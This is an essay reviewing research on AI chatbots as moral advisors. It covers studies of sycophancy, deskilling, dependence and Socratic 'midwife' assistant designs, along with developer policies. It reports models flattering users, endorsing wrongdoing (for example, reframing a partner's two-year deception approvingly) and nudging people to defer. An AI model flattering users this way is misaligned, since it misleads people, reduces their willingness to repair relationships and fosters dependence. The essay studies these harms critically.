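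Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They seldom did so bluntly. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

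Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit and read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they chatted with a model about a real conflict from their past. All participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the advisor took the user's side.

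| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, "AI" or "human" author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was weaker when people discussed their own lives. The change in how right they felt was about half as large as in the first experiment, and the change in willingness to repair was about a third as large. This would make sense if people bring their own knowledge to a real quarrel, and it is a reason to be careful with results from invented cases. Still, a one-point change on a seven-point scale is large for a single conversation about a past event.

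Participants also wrote messages to the other person. Of those who had read or heard disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose advisor had taken their side. Writing a message is closer to action than giving a rating, though nobody sent the messages.

All of these figures compare an agreeing advisor with a disapproving one. The experiment had no neutral advisor, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So the results could mean that flattery made people more stubborn, that criticism made them more contrite, or both. The flattering model in the live chat endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did at the time, so the experiment shows at least as much about what people might gain from a more critical advisor as about what they lose by using an ordinary one.

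Apologising more isn't always better. Reddit readers had agreed that the person was in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A person who habitually takes the blame could benefit from hearing that they did nothing wrong. The flattering model is worrying because it gave everyone this reassurance, so its approval couldn't show who deserved it.

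Cheng and colleagues found a possible reason people became less willing to repair their relationships. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If Maya's chatbot talks only about her exhaustion, she may not think about her father waiting by the phone. This resembles the worry about omitted options, because she has no reason to suspect anything is missing. Perhaps a reply could be kind to her and still describe his evening, but the experiments did not test this.

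Flattery does not obviously lead to deference. Maya already suspected that missing the call was forgivable, and the chatbot agreed. She still holds her own judgment, now with what looks like independent support. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the more objective people thought an advisor was, the more its flattery affected them. They relied on it as a second opinion when it was closer to a repetition of their own. The experiments also varied the verdict and the reasons together, so they cannot show which made people feel more in the right.

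Flattering replies affected participants' judgment just as much when they thought an AI had written them as when they thought a human had, even though they rated the supposedly human replies higher and trusted them more. Landes and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. People can sincerely say that they trust a chatbot less than a person and still be influenced by it just as much.

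People also like flattering advisors. Participants in the live chat rated the flattering model's replies as better and were more willing to return to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. This seems to conflict with Park and colleagues' finding that people often chose an advisor whose decision went against their values, but Park's participants were choosing between two options that decent people might take. Someone who has just quarrelled with a friend hopes to hear that the friend was at fault, so an advisor who shares their values but reaches the opposite conclusion is much less welcome.

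### Whether a warning helps

If flattery works by deceiving people about how independent the advisor is, telling them the truth should weaken its effect. This matters for Gerald Dworkin's view that influence is compatible with autonomy if people know about it and can still reflect on it.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a model that always took their side. The conflicts involved things like excluding someone or interfering in somebody else's business. A quarter of the participants saw no label, and another quarter saw a banner that identified the chatbot as AI. For the third group, the banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth group's banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

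The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation and made them slightly less keen to use it again. But the warned participants still felt they were in the right about as much as the others did, and they were not reliably more willing to repair the relationship.

The experiment leaves open the possibility that warnings help a little. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that a benefit smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, and their results are compatible with warnings reducing people's sense of being in the right by up to about 0.2. But in the live chat that Cheng and colleagues ran, a flattering advisor raised that sense by roughly 0.6 standard deviations compared with a critical one, so a reduction of 0.2 would still leave about two thirds of the difference.

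Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept the warning in general but think it does not apply to them. A model might also influence people by making them feel understood, and the warnings did not reduce that feeling. Either explanation is a problem for the prediction drawn from Dworkin's account. Maya could read the banner, believe it, trust the chatbot less, and still be just as sure that she need not ring her father. She would know about the influence but be unable to correct for it, which suggests that an honest description of an advisor is not enough to protect her ability to reflect.

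A specific disclosure might work better than a general one. At the end of the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues told every participant that the chatbot had taken their side because it was instructed to and had not judged their conduct. They collected no answers after that. Asking participants again whether they were in the right would have come close to testing whether users abandon a judgment when they learn that flattery produced it.

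## Whether reliance grows and moral skill fades

One conversation can change what Maya thinks about a missed phone call. Mill's prediction is about what has happened to her by the three-hundredth question. If he is right, she will by then judge worse on her own than if she had kept deciding for herself. People who share his worry often add that the habit feeds itself, in three steps:

1. The chatbot gives Maya a verdict. She adopts it without working through the question, so she misses a chance to practise.
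2. After many missed chances, she judges less well than she otherwise would, or trusts her own judgment less.
3. Deciding alone now feels harder, so she is more likely to hand over the next question.

If Maya's judgment gets worse and she doesn't notice, she has no new reason to ask the chatbot for advice. But if she loses confidence, she will ask more often, even if her judgment is as good as ever. So asking more often is not in itself evidence that someone's judgment has got worse.

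### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor called the loss of moral skills "moral deskilling" in a 2015 article. She borrowed the idea from the sociology of work, where it describes how machinists and artisans lost skills when machines took over the difficult parts of their jobs. Like Aristotle, she thinks people acquire practical wisdom by acting in many real situations and learning from them. Good motives are not enough, since a well-meaning person can comfort a grieving friend badly. If a technology removes the situations in which people practise, they may lose the skill or never acquire it.

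One of Vallor's examples was robots that care for people. A robot that looked after Maya's father would spare her some exhausting work but also remove many of her chances to learn patience. Vallor thought technology could also improve moral skills, so she was warning of a risk rather than predicting a decline.

One objection is that people often lose skills without being worse off. Few of us can shoe a horse or work out a square root by hand. If chatbots come to answer moral questions reliably, perhaps we could lose our skill in moral judgment and be no worse off either.

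The comparison fails because people need moral judgment to use a moral advisor. Maya has to notice that a situation raises a moral question, describe it fairly and decide whether she may hand it over. If her judgment fades, she could use even an excellent advisor badly, for example by not thinking to mention how her father feels about leaving his house. The objection is more convincing for narrower skills. If Maya forgets how much people usually spend on a wedding present, she can look it up every time and lose very little.

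### Whether people stop thinking when an answer is available

The first step requires that people think less when they can get an answer from an AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from "offloading", where people delegate a limited task, such as a sum, and stay in charge of the rest.

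Three experiments with 1,372 people used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time.

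That 80% exaggerates how much thinking the chatbot replaced. Participants consulted it on about 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of them. But they scored only 14 percentage points lower than people working alone. The chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, so perhaps two thirds of the people who followed them would have made a mistake anyway. The chatbot also briefly explained each answer, and bad reasoning may have persuaded some participants who read it carefully.

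Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. This complicates the second step, because Maya may feel surer of each decision she makes with the chatbot while feeling less able to make one without it.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, while the others rejected 20%. This is encouraging for puzzles, but people seldom get such prompt feedback on moral choices like Maya's.

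People do not surrender in every setting. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors who had the model would have done much better if they had simply adopted its answers. The cases were long and open-ended, so they resemble Maya's problem more than puzzles do. But doctors have training and a professional identity to defend, whereas Maya has no training in deciding what she owes her father.

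Shaw and Nave did not test people again without the chatbot, so none of this shows that a skill fades. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) offers some evidence from schoolwork, reporting that students with generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less of what the problems teach. The size of the effect depended on the students' age and whether anyone supervised them. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had saved time on narrow tasks without a similar decline, perhaps because students still had to work out what to do. But students are still acquiring the skill, so the result applies more to a teenager who has never settled a quarrel alone than to Maya, who has settled many.

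### Doctors after working with AI

The best measurements of skill in trained adults come from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared Polish doctors' unaided examinations before and after AI became routine at their clinics. The share of these examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, Sánchez reports. Sánchez treats the drop as suggestive, not conclusive. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, and other things may also have changed, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI.

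A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

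| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors did detectably better or worse afterwards than at the start. The trial could have missed a moderate loss, since the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and the trial had no comparison group that never used the software.

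Some doctors may even learn from computer-aided detection software. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a retrospective study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that training with the software improved the quality of trainees' later examinations. One would expect this if trainees learn partly by watching where an expert points.

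Spotting a polyp is most like the noticing involved in moral judgment. Maya needs to see that her father has gone quiet, much as a doctor needs to see a slight bump in a fold of tissue. But the colonoscopy software points things out unprompted, while a chatbot usually responds only when asked. So Maya still gets some practice at noticing, because she has to see that something is wrong before she can ask about it. She gets less practice at weighing what she has noticed, and we can learn little about that from polyp counts.

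There is still little research on AI and thinking in general. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concern AI, and most of those rely on self-reports. The reviewers call the erosion of higher-order thinking a hypothesis. They searched only for harms, so the review cannot show whether benefits outweigh them.

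### Losing confidence

There is more evidence that people feel less able to decide alone. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, all of whom used chatbots at least weekly, what it means to depend on one. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the two groups.

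Dependent participants described handing over decisions about work, health and where to eat, as well as "life decisions". One felt the need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Many said their abilities were weakening, and some had begun to doubt they had ever had them. One wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", but added that they knew they could learn new things without it.

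Milton and colleagues suggest that such feelings can make people rely on chatbots even more, as in the third step. Their questionnaire cannot show this, because each person answered it only once. People who already doubt themselves may be the ones who turn to chatbots, as with the donor who learned from their own logs how often they asked what to think. Many of the complaints about fading skills were about coding and coursework, and participants could easily have picked up the idea of "atrophy" from the news.

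Existing dependence questionnaires did not capture what these people described. Many of the questions are adapted from addiction research, and even the dependent group mostly disagreed with statements such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots". Someone can feel unable to decide alone without craving the chatbot or feeling upset when it is unavailable, so a researcher who used only such a questionnaire could conclude that Maya was not dependent.

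### Three weeks with the same chatbot

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether reliance grows. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes a trial in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming chatbot, a challenging one, a balanced one or none. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, which the researchers picked because the user might be about to do something unwise. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

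People with the affirming chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. The gap between the two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the balanced chatbot. This difference appeared early and then persisted, so it is not itself evidence that reliance keeps growing. Their feeling that the chatbot understood them did grow. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, though they spent as much time with other people as before.

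The trial did not measure moral judgment. Its closest measure was intellectual humility, roughly a readiness to accept that one might be wrong, and the affirming and balanced groups scored practically the same on it. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an affirming chatbot did not make people more inclined to blame the other person in a conflict, or less inclined to take that person's perspective, than a conversation with a balanced one. Earlier experiments found large effects on people's sense of being in the right, but those experiments compared flattery with disapproval.

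Cheng and colleagues later analysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 of the participants, using their method for detecting when people treat a chatbot as an oracle. People did this in 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The difference between the balanced chatbot and the other two is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. An average participant sent about 94 messages, so it amounts to roughly one extra request of this kind in three weeks. Not all of these requests are for verdicts.

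The challenging chatbot pointed out flaws in people's reasoning, yet they asked it for judgments as often as they asked the affirming one. This rules out the simplest explanation, that people keep asking for judgments because they enjoy being told they are right. Both chatbots took a position, and people may learn from a chatbot's replies what it is for, so they ask for more judgments from one that keeps giving them.

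People using the affirming chatbot increasingly asked for interpretations of themselves and others, while those using the challenging one increasingly asked for evaluations, such as whether they were being unreasonable. Of these requests, evaluations are the closest to moral verdicts, so a developer who makes a chatbot less flattering by having it argue with users might lead them to ask it for judgments of themselves more often.

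Oracle requests as a whole rose significantly over the three weeks only with the affirming chatbot, but this doesn't show that they rose faster there than with the other two. The correlation between time and the share of such requests was 0.62 for the affirming chatbot, 0.55 for the challenging one and 0.40 for the balanced one. The reported p-values are consistent with correlations across 12 points, presumably one for each session. With so few points, chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 0.62 and 0.40. Requests may have been rising with all three chatbots, perhaps because people were getting used to them.

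So the trial supports part of the third step. A chatbot's manner affects how often people hand over a judgment, and with at least one kind of chatbot they do so more over time. But the trial produced no evidence that a loss of skill or confidence caused this. Participants' certainty in their own views stayed flat or dipped slightly, and three weeks is probably too short for adults to lose their ability to reason about a friendship.

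### How approval shapes the next model

Reliance could also grow because the chatbots change. Developers train them partly on people's preferences, so if people prefer replies that tell them what to do, training will favour those replies. If those replies lead people to ask for verdicts more often, the next round of ratings will include more of these requests, and the cycle will repeat.

Cheng and colleagues used pairs of replies to train four small models to leave more of the judgment to the user, then showed 200 people replies from before and after the training. People tended to prefer the more directive reply, but they chose the less directive one when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. A reward model gave its lowest quality scores to the models that had become least directive, partly because they asked clarifying questions instead of answering at once.

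A developer who collects only the first kind of preference would therefore train a model to give more verdicts, even if users would choose differently after thinking about what they wanted from it. Approval ratings in Claude conversations also suggest this, although the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither rewarded nor penalised replies that took over the user's judgment. Whether the cycle occurs seems to depend on which scores a developer uses. Nobody has yet traced it through successive versions of a commercial chatbot.

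In a related test, Cheng and colleagues asked models to decide, before replying, what a user wanted. Three commercial models chose "a fast answer" 49% to 58% of the time, while four small open models did so at most 8% of the time. Training on approval could explain this, but so could many other differences between the models.

In this cycle, Maya could have the same skill and confidence as a year ago and still get more verdicts, because the chatbot now gives them more readily. The growth in oracle requests in people's donated logs therefore fits Mill's prediction but is only weak evidence for it.

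### Whether people become more alike

Mill also predicted that people who follow the same guide will come to resemble each other. Cheng and colleagues list uniform judgments among the risks of treating models as oracles, but they did not measure whether judgments became more uniform. The most relevant findings come from studies of writing. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote about social media with the help of a language model that favoured one opinion moved towards that opinion. The next year, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that short stories resembled each other more when their writers had received ideas from a model.

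In some experiments people moved towards a chatbot's moral verdict, but these studies mostly report average shifts, which don't show whether people's opinions became more alike. Suppose Maya, her brother and her aunt rate how far children must put their parents first, and answer 20, 50 and 80 out of 100. If a chatbot raises each answer by 10 points, the highest and lowest are still 60 points apart. If it instead moves each answer a quarter of the way towards its own position of 60, the answers become 30, 52.5 and 75, and the gap shrinks to 45. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to report how widely opinions were spread before and after the advice.

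Using several advisors would not necessarily preserve variety. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an app called Moot, in which five AI personas debate a user's life choices and vote on them. If the same model produces all five personas, they may share its assumptions about parents and careers, and Maya would have less reason to trust a four-to-one vote among them than the same vote among five relatives.

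### How to test unaided judgment

None of these studies measured people's unaided moral judgment before and after a long period of AI use, as a test of Mill's prediction would require. A study that did so could randomly assign people to three groups for a year. The first group's chatbot would give verdicts on their personal questions, the second group's would give only facts, and the third group would agree not to ask a chatbot such questions. Comparing the first two groups would help separate the effect of verdicts from the effect of using AI at all.

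Everyone would judge new cases without help at the start, after six months and at the end. Raters who did not know each person's group would score how they judged, including what they noticed or missed. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) offers a quick measure of reflective reasoning in morally charged decisions. This could supplement the raters' scores but not replace them, because someone can reflect at length and still overlook the father. Friends or relatives could also rate how considerate each person had been, since someone like Ursula, who acts well but explains herself badly, would do poorly on a written test.

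Researchers would measure confidence and reliance separately. They could ask participants how far they trusted their own judgment, then offer to sell them a verdict on a new dilemma for a small part of their payment. Participants who paid for a verdict they could have worked out themselves would show reliance in a way that is hard to fake.

The study would have to be large. To detect a gap of *d* standard deviations between two groups with 80% power, each group needs about 15.7(1 − *r*²)/*d*² people, where *r* is the correlation between scores at the start and at the end. If *d* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.7, each group needs about 200 people. But many participants would ignore their instructions and use whatever chatbot they liked. If this halved the gap between the groups, each would need about 800 people, plus replacements for those who dropped out.

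It would count against Mill's prediction if the verdict group adopted many verdicts without working through them and still did as well as the others at the end. If the group did worse, the six-month results would help explain why. If the self-feeding account is right, people whose skill or confidence had fallen by then should hand over more decisions in the second half of the year. If reliance grew just as fast among people who had lost neither, convenience or the chatbot's manner would be a better explanation.

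The researchers could then ask everyone to decide alone for a month and test them again. If the verdict group caught up, its members had only been out of practice, and Maya could probably protect her own judgment by settling some questions without the chatbot. Younger participants would need a longer follow-up, because some would be learning these skills for the first time.

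## How a midwife design works

Designers of midwife advisors hope to give people practice in moral reasoning instead of verdicts, because people who rely on verdicts may lose that practice. They took the image of the midwife from Plato, whose midwife was less gentle than theirs.

### Socrates and the midwives

In Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, Socrates asks the young mathematician Theaetetus what knowledge is. Theaetetus has tried before and never found an answer that satisfied him, but he can't stop worrying about the question, and Socrates calls this worry labour pains.

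Socrates explains that his mother, Phaenarete, was a midwife and that he practises her art on minds. Greek midwives were women past the age of childbearing, and Socrates likewise calls himself "sterile in point of wisdom" (Perseus Digital Library translation). He asks questions because he has no wisdom to teach. His companions make progress by finding ideas in themselves, not by learning anything from him. Like a midwife, he can bring on the pains and relieve them. But he also has to test whether each newborn idea is genuine or only looks it, which he considers the greatest part of his art. People are sometimes angry enough to bite him when he throws away their false ideas.

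The philosopher Myles Burnyeat wrote in *Socratic midwifery, Platonic inspiration* that scholars often refer to this passage but seldom examine it in detail. Midwifery differs from refutation, though the two are easy to confuse. In refutation, which scholars call *elenchus*, Socrates asks for a belief, gets the person to agree to other claims, and shows that these conflict with the belief. Several of Plato's dialogues end once he has shown that the person knows less than they thought.

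A midwife tests ideas in the same way, but first helps the person come up with one. When Theaetetus gets stuck, Socrates reminds him that he recently found a single description for many different square roots, and encourages him to try the same with knowledge and to have confidence in himself. Someone who only wanted to refute Theaetetus would have had no reason to remind him of that success or encourage him.

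Lara wants to model an assistant on Socrates as midwife because refutation tends to make people tense and hostile. In some dialogues Socrates claims to know nothing but still seems to argue for a doctrine. As a midwife he offers only a technique, which Lara thinks people would value as they value good care. This is a hopeful reading of Plato, because the people who wanted to bite Socrates were those he was helping as a midwife.

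### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers left out one part of the Socratic picture, the idea that people carry hidden knowledge from earlier lives. In their version, Maya forms a judgment about the job by checking her beliefs against the facts, against logic and against each other, rather than uncovering a judgment she already had. She gives the first answer and makes the final judgment, and the system never asks her to enter a list of values.

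This differs from two other kinds of system.

| | What Maya supplies | What the system does | What she has left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that decides for her | Facts about her situation | Applies its designer's morality | Obey |
| System that applies her values | Values she has chosen or ranked | Works out which option fits them best | Accept or reject the recommendation |
| Socratic assistant | A first answer and her reasons | Questions the answer and supplies facts | Defend, revise or replace the answer |

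A system that decides for people could control them directly, for instance through a brain implant, or get a government to punish anyone who disobeyed it. Lara and Deckers think such a system would judge badly as well as take away people's freedom. They imagine Geoff, who has always eaten mussels and finds unknown animals that look just like mussels on a beach. A computer using preset criteria would tell him to cook them. Geoff might change his mind if one of the animals spoke to him, but Lara and Deckers think a computer would lack the sensitivity to see why that mattered.

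They wrote this before chatbots could discuss almost any situation, and a talking mussel would probably prompt a comment from a current model. But if their argument is right, it also counts against their own proposal, because an assistant has to identify which facts matter morally in order to choose which questions to ask.

Systems that apply the user's values include Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor and an earlier design by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, in which users pick values from a list and rank them. Someone who wanted to be a good Catholic could use a version that Catholic experts had designed. Lara and Deckers object that users could change their values at any time but probably wouldn't, especially if a reliable machine kept giving them advice based on the old ones. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, add that such a system could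 become an echo chamber. It would help someone with cruel principles be consistently cruel, and designers who banned those principles would be taking a moral position of their own.

The Socratic assistant would have six functions. It would check factual claims, ask what people mean by important words, point out faulty logic, compare their conclusions with ethical theories and common opinion, warn them when they are in no state to think well, and help them carry out their decisions. Its questions might include "Is this your last reason?" and "What about this other reason?"

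Teachers used similar software long before chatbots. Lara and Deckers describe a program about Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who insisted on his right to stop treatment. The program showed users interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. Every so often it asked them whether Cowart should have been free to die, then gave them information or a point of view that might change their minds.

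Lara developed the assistant further in 2021 and called it SocrAI. Among other things, she added a seventh function, which uses virtual reality to help users look at a decision from other people's positions. The 2019 paper had already suggested virtual reality as a way to motivate people. Maya, for example, might take her father's place in his kitchen for an evening, waiting for the phone to ring. Lara wanted this to show users what others think and feel without pushing them to feel sorry for anyone, though the experience would very likely move Maya anyway.

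The 2019 paper suggested that people would trust an assistant more if it matched their personality and emotional state. By 2021 Lara had reversed this recommendation and thought designers should avoid such techniques, along with any human or animal form, because they could make users dependent or easy to manipulate. The AI advisors most people now use are warm, personal chatbots, which are much closer to the design Lara rejected.

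SocrAI would judge how well Maya argues, but not what she should do. If it told her that an argument was invalid and she dropped the argument without seeing why, she would still be deferring to it, though about logic and not about her father. Lara would let users stop the conversation at any point and ask where the assistant got its information. That would help Maya check facts, but she would also need to ask it to explain the supposed mistake in her argument.

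### One conversation in two styles

Suppose Maya asks "Should I go?" and the chatbot tells her to stay another year, because her father's need for her matters more than her career and other offers will come. It has predicted how her career will go, supplied the principle that need comes before ambition, weighed this against everything else she mentioned, and reached a conclusion. Maya has described her situation and can now accept or reject the advice.

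A midwife advisor might handle the same question like this.

| What happens | What the step does |
|---|---|
| The assistant asks which way she is leaning. She says she should stay, because good daughters don't leave. | Gets a first answer from her to examine |
| It explains how early dementia tends to progress, and mentions that employers sometimes agree to a later start. | Supplies facts and an option |
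| It asks what she means by "leave". She says she would ring every day and fly home when she could. | Clarifies a concept |
| It asks whether she thought badly of her cousin, who moved abroad while his mother was ill. She didn't. | Checks consistency |
| It asks what the difference is. She says her cousin's father was at home, while her own father lives alone. | Challenges her reason and lets her improve it |
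| It asks what her father would say. She realises she hasn't asked him. | Brings in another person's view |
| It asks what she wants to do next. She decides to talk to him on Saturday, and it suggests choosing the time of day when he is clearest. | Leaves the decision to her and helps her carry it out |

Maya started with a rule about daughters and found she didn't quite believe it. She worries instead that nobody would be at home with him. She can use that reason again, for instance if her aunt offers to take him in, whereas the verdict would have applied only to this job and this year.

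The midwife conversation also took much longer, and Maya still doesn't know whether to go. It went smoothly because she is articulate and had a first answer ready. Someone who replied "I have no idea" would need more of the help Socrates gave Theaetetus before they had an answer to test.

### Later variants

*Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?* argues that chatbots that recommend things through conversation can ask questions without making users reflect, because users can answer every question with whatever they most want at that moment. The paper therefore proposes a "second friction" on top of the dialogue itself, with more inquisitive questions designed to get past users' immediate desires. If an assistant asked Maya whether she preferred a one-year or a two-year contract, she could answer without thinking about her father. If it asked whether she was glad to have a reason to get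 away, she would have to consider whether she wants to be moved by that wish, which is the kind of reflection that Gerald Dworkin thought autonomy requires.

Another variant would withdraw its support as the user improves, as teachers do when they give a beginner a lot of help and gradually take it away. In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross called such temporary help "scaffolding". An assistant could at first ask Maya who else her decision affects. Once she had mentioned this unprompted in several conversations, it would stop asking and speak up only when she left somebody out. Later it might just invite her to write down a decision and report back a month later on how it went.

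In *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), an interview with Nautilus, the philosopher Jon Rueda called the Socratic assistant promising but worried that people might come to depend on such systems and lose moral skills. Rueda was even more cautious about children, who are only beginning to develop their autonomy. Lara expects users to learn to decide on their own, but the 2021 safeguards against dependence mostly concern emotional attachment. Plato offers little guidance here, because in the midwife passage Socrates describes companions who left him too soon and lost what they had gained, but nobody who outgrew him.

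The assistant would have difficulty knowing when to withdraw. Maya might mention her brother every time only because she has learned to expect the question. To find out, the assistant would have to stop asking for a while and see whether she still thought of him.

Galatolo and colleagues complain that Lara and Deckers never specified how their assistant should reason, and offer a formal account. The assistant receives a description *q* of a moral problem and a set *V* of abstract values, such as loyalty. It then works through four steps:

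1. It lists the actions that would count as responses to the problem.
2. It predicts the likely consequences of each action.
3. It turns each relevant value *v* into a precept *p* for this particular situation, which the paper writes as ψ(*q*, *v*) = *p*.
4. It checks each consequence against each precept, and records 1 if the consequence satisfies the precept and 0 if it contradicts it.

In the third step, the assistant assumes that Maya is loyal and asks what she would have to do for that to be true. One such precept might be "See him often enough that he still feels you are part of his life." The paper calls this abductive reasoning, because it works backwards from a description to something that would make the description fit. The fourth step is to deduce whether Maya satisfies the precept if the contract allows two trips home a year. The models that Galatolo and colleagues tested were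 better at applying precepts than at deriving them.

In this scheme, values stay the same from case to case but precepts change, because Galatolo and colleagues doubt that any precept, even "Do not lie", is valid everywhere. The scheme has no rule for weighing one precept against another, so if taking the job satisfies one and contradicts another, Maya has to decide which matters more.

But the assistant does nearly all the other reasoning, and she reads it. Galatolo and colleagues think people improve by reading sound moral reasoning, while Lara and Deckers think, as Mill would have, that they improve by doing the reasoning themselves.

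In *The Maieutic Machine* (2026), the computer scientist Francesca Rossi is less concerned with how the assistant reasons than with how developers judge it. ("Maieutic" comes from the Greek for midwifery.) Developers mostly ask whether a model's answers are accurate, relevant and clear. Rossi would also ask whether the conversation brought out an assumption the person had not noticed, or helped them form a more thoughtful judgment instead of adopting the system's. By that standard, even a brilliant reply would fail if Maya simply obeyed it. Rossi's machine might instead ask Maya to state the best objection to her own view, or to say what she would decide if one fact changed.

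### What developers have adopted

OpenAI has publicly adopted part of this approach. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that when a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the user reason about the decision and not supply the answer. It described its aim as "guiding—not deciding" and said it would soon introduce new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions. Three weeks later, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it acknowledged that people were bringing ChatGPT "deeply personal decisions".

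According to the August statement, ChatGPT should help by "asking questions, weighing pros and cons". A midwife would ask the questions but leave the weighing to Maya. If ChatGPT listed the arguments for leaving and for staying and told her that the arguments for staying were stronger, it would effectively be telling her to stay.

OpenAI also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Return visits would be a less reliable measure of a successful midwife advisor, since Maya would gradually need it less for decisions like this one. She might still come back every day for recipes, so the company would notice the change only if it tracked return visits by subject.

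OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models how to behave and how to rank conflicting instructions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that a few rules are fixed, but most are defaults that users or businesses building on its models can change. One reason it gives is respect for human autonomy. OpenAI says that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

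OpenAI doesn't want ChatGPT to raise ethical questions in every conversation. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first insists on ethical questions about the business. This is consistent with the policy on break-ups, because that user asks a practical question and Maya asks a moral one. But it suggests that a midwife design should wait for the user to invite moral questions. In its August statement, OpenAI doesn't say what ChatGPT should do if Maya has already thought the question through and wants an opinion. She can get one by asking only if "no answer" is a default, like tone or length, rather than a fixed rule. OpenAI also says that "our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so its documents are better evidence of what the company wants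 than of how ChatGPT would answer Maya.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, by contrast treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just supply it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is bad for them. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking.

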